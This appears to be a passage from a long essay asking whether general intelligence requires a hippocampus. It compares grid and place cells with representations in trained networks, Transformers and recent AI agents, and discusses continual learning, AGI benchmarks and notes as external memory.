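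Sorscher and colleagues also report that trained networks predict recordings from real neurons better than hand-designed models do. This is not good evidence that the networks work like the brain, because Schaeffer and colleagues found another explanation. To make such predictions, researchers fit a weighted combination of a network's units to each neuron. A network with more varied activity gives them more to combine, so it tends to fit better whether or not it works like a brain. Other groups have found the same relationship between variety and fit in studies of macaque vision and human hearing.

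### When a lattice is the best code

By 2026 researchers had moved on to debating which combination of demands makes grid cells the best solution. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington explain the advantage of a lattice by comparing three ways to update a position.

With place cells, updating the animal's position is easy. If the cell for one spot is active and the animal steps north, the cell for the next spot north should become active. However, every spot needs its own cell. Cells that each fire at several scattered spots can together mark many more positions, because each position has its own combination of active cells. But a step north then changes each combination differently, so the brain would have to learn each change separately. Grid cells in one module avoid this because their lattices are shifted copies of one another, so a step north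 passes activity from a given cell to the same neighbour wherever the animal is. Several modules together supply the large number of combinations.

The best code also depends on how flexibly the rest of the system can read it. A linear readout only adds up the activity of the cells, each with a fixed weight, whereas a nonlinear one can respond to particular combinations. Dorrell and Whittington computed the best code for a small number of neurons in each case:

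| Readout | No need to track movement | Must track movement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Place cells are the best code whenever neurons are plentiful. Several modules of grid cells, the arrangement found in rats, are therefore best only for a system that tracks its own movement, has few neurons for doing so and can read the modules in combination. He and Wu instead ask how a finite memory can count, and arrive at rings.

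Dorrell and Whittington are less critical of the trained networks than Schaeffer and colleagues are. They point out that a need for fine-tuning is not an objection in itself, because the brain could be tuned that way. They take the missing surrounds much more seriously. But networks trained without surrounds, under other constraints, have also developed grid-like units. Schaeffer and others later obtained several modules this way, so the critics' own work supports the view that a lattice can be a good solution.

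Some standard recurrent networks develop both grid-like units and units that fire in parallel stripes. In these networks, the striped units seem to do the path integration, and the network can track position without the grid-like units. In rats and mice, however, the evidence suggests that grid cells do help with path integration. When Gil and colleagues removed a receptor from neurons in and around the entorhinal cortex of mice, the grid cells lost their regular firing, other spatial cells were largely unaffected, and the mice became worse at path integration.

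### Maps in the memory of navigating agents

A network could hold a map in some form other than grid-like units. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps in agents that sensed only their own movement. They trained the agents by trial and error to reach a point at a given distance and direction. The agents' networks consisted of general-purpose parts with no built-in bias toward maps.

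In buildings they had never entered, the agents reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time. They drew on memories of roughly 1,000 past steps, followed walls, and took shortcuts. Some units responded to collisions, and the researchers could reconstruct maps of the surroundings from the agents' memories. The maps were selective because the agents tended to forget detours they had made while exploring.

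James Gornet and Matt Thomson got a similar result with visual input in 2024. They trained a network to predict the next image an agent would see as it moved through a virtual world. The network had no access to coordinates, but distances in its internal representation came to match distances in the world. Single units also responded to overlapping neighbourhoods, rather like place cells.

These results support the format reading better than the grid-like units do, because the designers did not train the networks to produce map-like outputs. Representing where things are apparently helps an agent reach a destination or predict what it will see next. But Guest and Martin's objection to brain studies applies here too, because researchers may be able to extract a map that the agent doesn't use. Both tasks also involve moving through space, where a map is most likely to help.

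### Place-like units without a spatial task

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, questioned whether place-like units have anything to do with space. They built a virtual laboratory in which a simulated agent could stand at any of 289 points and look in 24 directions, giving 6,936 views. They passed these views to networks designed to recognise objects in photographs, a task in which the viewer's position is irrelevant. Some of the networks had been trained to recognise objects, and others were untrained, with random connections.

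Luo and colleagues left the networks unchanged and fitted a linear readout to predict the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall. They fitted it to the views from some of the points, often 30 per cent, and tested it on the rest. The predictions were far better than chance in every network, even the untrained ones.

They then classified the units by criteria that neuroscientists use. Many units in their main network, VGG-16, qualified as place, head-direction or border cells, and most of these responded to a mixture of place and direction. This is probably because neighbouring points offer nearly the same view. A unit that responds strongly to the view from one point will also respond to the views from the points around it, so its activity will form a patch on the floor plan even if nothing in the network represents the room.

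Luo and colleagues then tested whether these units mattered. They ranked the units by how much they resembled each cell type, removed the highest-ranked ones and fitted a new readout to the rest. The error hardly changed, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similarly small effect. Removing the units the original readout had relied on most increased the error more, but some information about position remained. Luo and colleagues conclude that such cell types arise in any sufficiently complex system and play no special part in representing space, and that neuroscientists should stop searching for them.

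The editors of *eLife* called the findings of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* important and the evidence for its conclusion incomplete. The reviewers raised several good objections. The study found no grid cells, so it leaves out half of the code in dispute. Units that depend on the view should stop responding in darkness, but several kinds of spatial cell in rodents keep firing. When an experimenter moves a landmark, the preferred directions of a rat's head-direction cells all turn together, including those that face away from the landmark. A unit that only responds to a view would not do that. Place units that ignored direction were also a small minority in the networks.

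One reviewer added that decoding position is different from navigating. In the reviewer's view, to show that place-like units are unnecessary for navigation, Luo and colleagues would need to damage those units in a network that navigates. They replied that they were proposing a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that anyone who claims a special role for a cell type should first rule out that hypothesis.

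The study is a valuable baseline for machines as well as animals, because finding a place-like unit in a network shows very little until someone has compared the network with an untrained one. Other work supports this caution. *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells* (2025) found that every neuron it covered in the upper CA1 of mice carried information about position in familiar surroundings, so place cells may not be a separate class. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* argues that specially learned input connections cannot easily explain how real place cells behave.

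The stronger claim, that the cells are superfluous, is not justified for animals. Refitting the readout after each removal shows that the other units carry the same information, but a rat's brain might not be able to switch to those units at once. When Gobbo and colleagues silenced cells in CA1, rats that relied on the room to navigate made errors.

If Luo and colleagues are right that place-like units appear in any complex network that processes views, then every intelligent system that can see has them. The cell-code reading would then be true of place cells, but only trivially, just as every computer gives off heat that does none of the computing. A defender of the cell-code reading needs to show that the units contribute to intelligence, and this is harder to show when an untrained network has them and can do nothing useful.

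### Attention and a model of the hippocampus

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) worked out a mathematical link between the Transformer's design and the hippocampus in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*. This is more surprising than finding a few units that resemble cells in the brain, because the Transformer's designers did not have the brain in mind. They started from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that learns to predict what it will meet next on a walk.

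Suppose a walker sees a cat, goes north and sees a dog, goes east and sees a frog, goes south and sees a pig, and then goes west. The walk has closed a square, so the next sight should be the cat. The walker has never gone west from the pig before, so remembering past steps isn't enough. The model finds the answer as follows:

1. It keeps a code *g* for its current location and updates the code after every move, using connections specific to that kind of move. This part corresponds to the entorhinal cortex.
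2. At each location it stores a memory that ties *g* to the sight there, *x*, after a single exposure. This part corresponds to the hippocampus.
3. To predict a sight, it works out the code for the next location and compares it with the location code in every stored memory.
4. It adds up the stored sights, giving more weight to those whose locations match better.

Whittington and colleagues simplified the retrieval to a single pass and assumed that some extra weights stay constant. Steps 3 and 4 then reduce to

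retrieved sight ∝ Σ (*g*ₙₒw · *g*ₚₐₛₜ) *x*ₚₐₛₜ

where the sum runs over all stored memories and the dot measures how similar two codes are.

In attention, each item in the input has a query, a key and a value. The Transformer compares the current query with the keys of the other items and adds up their values, weighted by the match:

output = Σ softmax(query · key) value

If the location codes serve as queries and keys, and the sights serve as values, the two formulas differ only in the softmax, a function that exaggerates differences between the scores and makes the weights add up to one. Say the walker's new location code scores 4 against the memory of the cat, 1 against the dog and the pig, which were next door, and 0 against the frog. Without the softmax, the cat gets 4/6 of the weight, or 67 per cent. With the softmax, which the Transformer uses, the scores become e⁴, e¹, e¹ and e⁰,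 and the cat gets 89 per cent.

Whittington and colleagues then built a Transformer along these lines. Its queries and keys carried only location, and its values carried only sights. It learned its location codes from the moves, whereas Transformers at the time usually marked input order with fixed sine and cosine waves. After training, some location codes resembled grid cells and others resembled cells that fire in bands. Each unit that computed the softmax responded in one part of an environment, and that location changed at random in a new environment, much as place cells remap. The Transformer also learned faster than the original model, although Whittington and colleagues do not claim that the comparison was fair.

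Whittington and colleagues link a modified Transformer to one model of the hippocampus, so the link's relevance to the brain depends on how accurate that model is. They base their case on the equations, saying that similar-looking cells would not be enough to relate Transformers to the brain. They also note that people with major hippocampal damage can talk and understand speech. They suggest that the cortex may perform a similar operation for language using its own short-term memory, and that the hippocampus may become involved when the brain has to store memories for longer or connect distant regions.

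If that is right, the matching operation can run in hippocampal tissue, in cortex or on a chip, which fits the functional reading and counts against the organ reading. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise compares attention to the hippocampus, because both bind scattered items together and recover a context from part of it. It calls the analogy functional and independent of what the system is made of. But attention was an engineering choice that worked well, and its success does not show that every capable system must store and retrieve in this way.

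### Counting characters

Whittington's Transformer moved through a simulated space, whereas an ordinary language model only reads text. Researchers at Anthropic still found something like place cells in one of the company's Claude models. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text whose lines all end near the same width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it reads text in chunks, often whole words, rather than character by character.

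*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes ten "features" that track this number. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity across many units. Researchers extract features with a separately trained tool because single units tend to mix several meanings. Each of the ten is active over its own range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. At one word, for example, a feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 were both active, which put the count between 45 and 55. The ranges widen as the count rises, as they do when animals and people judge numbers. The same family of features appeared when the researchers changed the size of their extraction tool.

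The researchers compare these features to place cells, which they closely resemble in one respect. Each covers a stretch of a continuous quantity, and several overlapping ones together give a finer estimate than any one could. The model has a very different history from the hippocampus, so finding the same solution in both is good evidence that it is useful. However, a line of text has only one dimension, so we can't tell from it whether the model would use a triangular lattice for anything. Without these features, the model would probably break its lines in the wrong places, but nothing yet suggests that it would reason any worse.

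## General-purpose AI systems built without a hippocampus

The Claude model that counts characters belongs to a family of systems that write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject. They contain no biological neurons, so if any of them is generally intelligent, general intelligence does not require an actual hippocampus. Whether it requires something that works like one is harder to test on these systems, because they do have ways of storing new experience. The main dispute is over how good those ways are and whether they do the hippocampus's job.

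### What current systems can do

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct.

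*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Physics gives a cleaner test of what a system can do alone. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without hints, at an average cost of under $3. Some of its answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. Without internet access, Astra still solved 46. Many of the problems rely on formulas from specialist papers, so the model must have memorised much of the literature. Physicists still had to choose the problems.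 In the experience of Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, current agents are also poor at replacing a question that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting.

Reliability falls quickly on longer jobs. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Some runs last much longer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

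### Where they keep what they learn

A language model's general knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text. After that, they normally stay fixed, so what a user types doesn't change them.

Information the model picks up after training has to be stored outside its weights. Its context window holds the text it can consult while it writes, such as the conversation so far, and attention finds the relevant parts by the matching operation that Whittington and colleagues compared with the hippocampus. A retrieval tool can search an outside collection of documents and copy passages into the window. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, can also write notes to a file and reread them later.

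| Store | When new material enters | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | During training, over very many examples | Until the developer trains the model again |
| Context window | At once | Until the session ends or the window fills up |
| Document collection | When someone adds a document | As long as someone keeps it |
| Agent's notes | When the agent decides to write | As long as the files exist |

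*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn on the job, describes all learning by such systems with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system stores outside them, e for new experience and U for the procedure that updates the system. In an agent with fixed weights, U changes only s, so the result is always (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Suppose an agent discovers that a company writes its dates with the day first. It records this in a file, and the next week it behaves differently only because it reads that record.

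Results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much these outside stores matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn how each game works and what its goal is. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of an earlier model's poor play to software that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time.

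Astra's scores show a similar effect. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. This is the nearest thing to a lesion experiment on a general-purpose AI, since the weights were the same and the main difference was the record of recent thought. Losing part of that record lowered the score by more than a third. The model was not helpless without the full record, but it could still carry some notes forward.

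External stores can also hold far more than a model can read at once. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens (words or pieces of words), Alpöge's 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens. A context window of a million tokens would hold less than 1 per cent of the proof.

### Why a network that learns fast forgets

Letting the weights change with every experience fails because a network trained on one thing after another can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that researchers showed this in 1989. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, for example, taught a network to add one to small numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first skill as it acquired the second.

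James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly based their 1995 theory of the hippocampus, complementary learning systems, on this problem. A very small network can show the difficulty. Its only output is the strength of its prediction that an animal flies, calculated by adding one weight for each feature it detects. Suppose "bird" and "robin" each have a weight of 0.5. For a robin, the output is 1, which is correct.

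Now the network is shown its first penguin, whose own weight is 0. It outputs 0.5 when it should output 0. The usual learning rule lowers every active weight by the error times a learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, one update corrects the output, because "bird" falls to 0.25 and "penguin" to −0.25, which add up to 0. But the output for a robin is now 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and the output for every other bird the network was trained on has also dropped by 0.25.

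At a rate of 0.05, one lesson lowers the output for robins only slightly, to 0.975, but the output for penguins is still 0.45. The network needs many lessons, with robins mixed in, to correct both errors together. With only these two birds, the weights settle at ⅓ for "bird", ⅔ for "robin" and −⅓ for "penguin", which gives the right answer for both.

Giving every bird a separate weight and dropping the shared one wouldn't solve the problem, because the shared weight is what lets the network predict with some confidence that an unfamiliar bird can fly. McClelland and his colleagues found the same conflict in a larger network already trained on facts about birds, fish, trees and flowers. It learned about penguins quickly when trained on them alone, but this damaged its older knowledge, whereas mixing penguins in with the older facts slowed learning and preserved that knowledge.

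Their theory is that the brain divides the work:

1. The hippocampus records an event at once, in a pattern of activity that overlaps little with its other patterns, so the new record does not disturb the old ones.
2. During rest and sleep it replays the event, among many others.
3. Each replay changes connections in the neocortex very slightly.
4. After enough replays, the neocortex holds the knowledge and no longer needs the hippocampus to recall it.

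This would explain why people who lose the hippocampus often forget the last few years before the damage but remember their youth.

The theory gives a good reason for any learner with shared weights to have a separate fast store, but it is a weaker argument that a learner needs one. Since 2016, engineers have reduced overwriting by replaying old examples, as the hippocampus is supposed to do, by restricting changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, and by adding new units for new tasks. Storing information in computer files avoids the problem altogether, since saving one file does not alter the others.

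Current agents have both parts of the system that McClelland and his colleagues described, a slow learner in the weights and a fast store in the context window and notes. They normally lack the transfer from the fast store to the slow learner. An agent can keep an exact record of yesterday, but its weights don't change, however often it repeats a task, until its developer trains it again. People with developmental amnesia have nearly the opposite problem. Jon cannot keep a record of yesterday, but he can learn and retain new facts with enough repetition.

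### A score of zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems as having "amnesia". It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its measure of AGI uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern IQ tests are based, and divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

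Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The questions include what someone discussed with you yesterday and the main conflict in a film you saw last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues count a long context window as working memory, and they call using it for lasting storage a "contortion" that hides a weakness. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that retrieval finds facts in a database but doesn't give a model a memory of its own experience. They suggest adding a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

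In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Part of the argument is also out of date. Claude worked on Fermat's last theorem for 11 days, so some combination of context window, notes and saved code can now sustain a task of that length.

A system that scored zero for storage and full marks for everything else would get 90 per cent overall. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks this too generous and doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the penalty for a weakness adjustable through an exponent, p. Its measure raises each score to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With nine perfect scores and one zero, the total is 0.9 to the power 1/p, which is 90 per cent if p is 1, 81 per cent if p is 0.5 and 35 per cent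 if p is 0.1. The total approaches zero as p does.

The choice of p determines whether memory storage is necessary before anyone tests a system. If p is 1, memory storage is one useful ability among ten, but if p is near 0, a system without it cannot be generally intelligent. Psychologists have in effect chosen a high value for people. H.M. would have failed nearly every question about the previous weekend, yet nobody concluded that he had lost his intelligence.

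### Learning on the job

*Continual Learning Exam* tests this ability more directly. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from 89 occupational roles. Each task is a series of five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The agent keeps its notes throughout, while its weights stay fixed.

The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the ladders. Two versions of GPT-5.6 passed 33.2 per cent. Systems typically gained 5.3 percentage points when they received an explanation and a second attempt after failing a level.

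These look like the scores of systems that learn badly, but the locked levels make them hard to interpret. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75 per cent chance of passing any level it reached would pass the first level 75 per cent of the time, the second 56 per cent and the fifth 24 per cent. On average it would pass 46 per cent of all levels and finish 24 per cent of the ladders, almost exactly what the best system did. The best system could therefore be fairly good at each job without using experience, or it could be relying on its notes to keep up as the jobs get harder. Telling these apart would require deleting the notes between levels and measuring how far the score fell.

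The benchmark is already a little out of date, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, but there is other evidence that agents seldom build on what they have learned. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented its own shorthand for the games, but according to Huxiu's article, it discards this notation afterwards and does not carry it over to other tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learners in five tiers, from those that follow fixed rules about what to remember to those that set their own research agenda. It places today's agents in the lowest tier, though they show signs of the second, in which an agent decides for itself what to keep.

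### Thought as navigation

Complementary learning systems theory requires a fast memory store but not a map, whereas Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the research company Numenta, thinks intelligence depends on maps throughout the neocortex. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he describes the neocortex as about 150,000 small columns, each of which learns models of things by linking what it senses to positions in a reference frame. When you touch a coffee cup, a column that tracks your fingertip's position on the cup can predict that the finger will meet the handle if it moves left. Hawkins supposes that evolution copied this mechanism from the older system of grid and place cells, and that people think about mathematics or politics by moving through more abstract frames. He also supposes that truly intelligent machines will need reference frames.

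In his theory, general intelligence requires the cell code or the format, but not the hippocampus. This could explain why H.M. still reasoned normally after his operation, since it left most of his neocortex in place.

Safron and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (G-SLAM) as unification framework*, fault Hawkins for neglecting the hippocampus. They start from the problem of a robot that must map an unknown building while working out its own position in it, when each task depends on the other. Their robot software builds a graph in which each node joins a position to a view. When the robot recognises a place it has been before, it links the two visits in the graph and corrects everything it recorded in between.

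They propose that all thinking works this way. A sudden insight would be a loop closing, when someone realises that two lines of thought have arrived at the same point. Fitting new knowledge into old would be adjusting the graph afterwards. Their evidence includes how often people use spatial language for abstract things, as when an argument "goes" somewhere. They call much of this speculative, but suggest that reverse-engineering the hippocampal system may be the most viable path to AI that can reason and plan.

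Four years later, machines reason and plan well, but their developers mostly trained large Transformers on text instead. That counts against the forecast, but less against the theory, because a Transformer may have developed maps during training without anyone building them in.

GPT-5's scores in *A Definition of AGI* are some evidence that abstract reasoning doesn't require spatial skill. The model got full marks for mathematics and 7 out of 10 for reasoning, but zero for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes, and zero for finding a path through a maze. If mathematical thought were a kind of navigation, one would expect the mathematical and spatial scores to be closer. However, the model got only half marks for perception, so it may have failed the spatial tests because it processed the images poorly. Mathematical thought could also rely on an abstract map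 of ideas that doesn't help with folding shapes.

Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 fits the theory better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's notes as a compact model of the scene, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and the order in which moves had to be made. A record of positions and relations that supports planning is a map by most definitions. But Astra wrote it in a code-like algebra, which is closer to Fodor's language of thought, and the games were laid out in space, so almost any solver would note positions.

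The preprint *Towards AGI: the hippocampus is something you need* proposes that the hippocampus maintains predictions over short and long spans of time, which gives the brain many more chances to compare what it expected with what happened. This might explain why animals with a hippocampus learn from much less data than popular AI systems. Despite the title, this argument about efficiency could show at most that a hippocampus helps. The mice that Zheng and colleagues bred without one also learned a route after a single success, though they explored more slowly.

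Whether AI needs more data than people do depends on whether training is included. Training takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Once trained, however, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, so it can learn a new game from very little experience.

### Whether any of them is generally intelligent

One of these systems can refute the organ reading only if it is generally intelligent. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, argues that the best ones already are "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). It asks for comparisons between people and machines that don't favour the human way of doing things. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, summarises the case as resting on Alan Turing's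 test and on the range of problems that AI can handle. It finds faults in the details but objects mainly to the question, and complains that the *Nature* paper slides from "general intelligence" to the technical-sounding "AGI".

Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure particular skills under controlled conditions, so success on them does not amount to general intelligence. This objection was stronger in February than it is now. The Riemann hypothesis was not a benchmark, and nobody had published the answers to the physics problems. Stored answers, like those in Block's look-up machine, cannot explain a proof that nobody had found before, and they probably don't explain answers that only a few experts knew.

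In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Others use stricter standards. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, current systems rated as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, and the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said early in 2026 that AGI could be five years away. ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would not prove AGI.

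Huxiu's article argues that AGI has not arrived, because people would have stopped arguing about it if it had. This does not follow. The article describes four incompatible definitions of AGI, based on economic value, learning efficiency, the profile of abilities and the acceleration of research, and people who hold different definitions can keep disagreeing whatever the machines do.

The case of H.M. is a more useful standard than any of these for judging whether a hippocampus is necessary. If he was generally intelligent after his operation because he could still reason about new problems, then Astra, which solves harder problems on far more subjects, is hard to exclude on grounds of memory. In that sense a hippocampus is unnecessary, and the machines confirm what the patients' cases already suggested. If general intelligence must include learning that lasts, H.M. did not have it, and today's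 agents have it only in part. Someone who takes this view can still hold that lasting memory is necessary, but has to accept any mechanism that supplies it, not just the hippocampus found in mammals.

### Notes as a memory

In a 1998 article, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up. If they are right, an agent's files are part of its memory. Piccinini's proofs also allow some of a navigator's landmarks to be outside its head.

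Notes fit the wording of the functional reading well enough, because an agent can use them to store a fact after one exposure, keep it for months and combine it with others. HippoRAG, a retrieval system from 2024, imitates the hippocampal index that Teyler and DiScenna proposed. It uses a language model to turn documents into a network of linked names. A search then spreads from the names in a question to connected passages, including some that share no words with the question.

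The objection of Hendrycks and colleagues is still serious, because a note contains only what its author thought worth writing down. The hippocampus records a lot that nobody selected, which is why you can often recall the weather during a conversation you had no reason to remember. A complete transcript would avoid this selection, but someone would have to find the relevant line among millions. Notes also convey skill poorly. Someone who has read careful notes on how to negotiate is still a beginner, whereas taking part in a hundred negotiations changes how they see the next one.

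These are differences in quality, though, and the weakest reading requires only some mechanism. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support that reading, since losing even part of the running record seriously hurt performance. An agent without any store of recent events probably could not finish a task that takes 11 days.

### Borrowed hippocampi

Someone who thinks the hippocampus is necessary could still object that almost all of a language model's training text came from people with working hippocampi, who explored the world, remembered what happened and wrote it down. The model may be intelligent only because of their memories, just as Block attributed the look-up machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers.

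This is partly right. Astra could solve most of the physics problems offline only because physicists had filled the literature with formulas. Alpöge, who steered Claude for months, has a hippocampus too, and his memory must have provided some of that project's continuity.

But this argument places the hippocampus in a system's history, not in the system itself, and by that standard people borrow as well. Jon learned most of what he knows from other people, and nobody credits his intelligence to their hippocampi. What matters is whether the learner can go beyond what it received. Claude's training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the answers to the 49 physics problems were unpublished.

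A separate, open question is whether a general intelligence could arise without learning from material that people produced. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person, but these are board games with fixed rules. Every AI system with a broad range of abilities has learned from human-produced material. Building one that learns only from its own experience would settle the question, but no one has yet succeeded.
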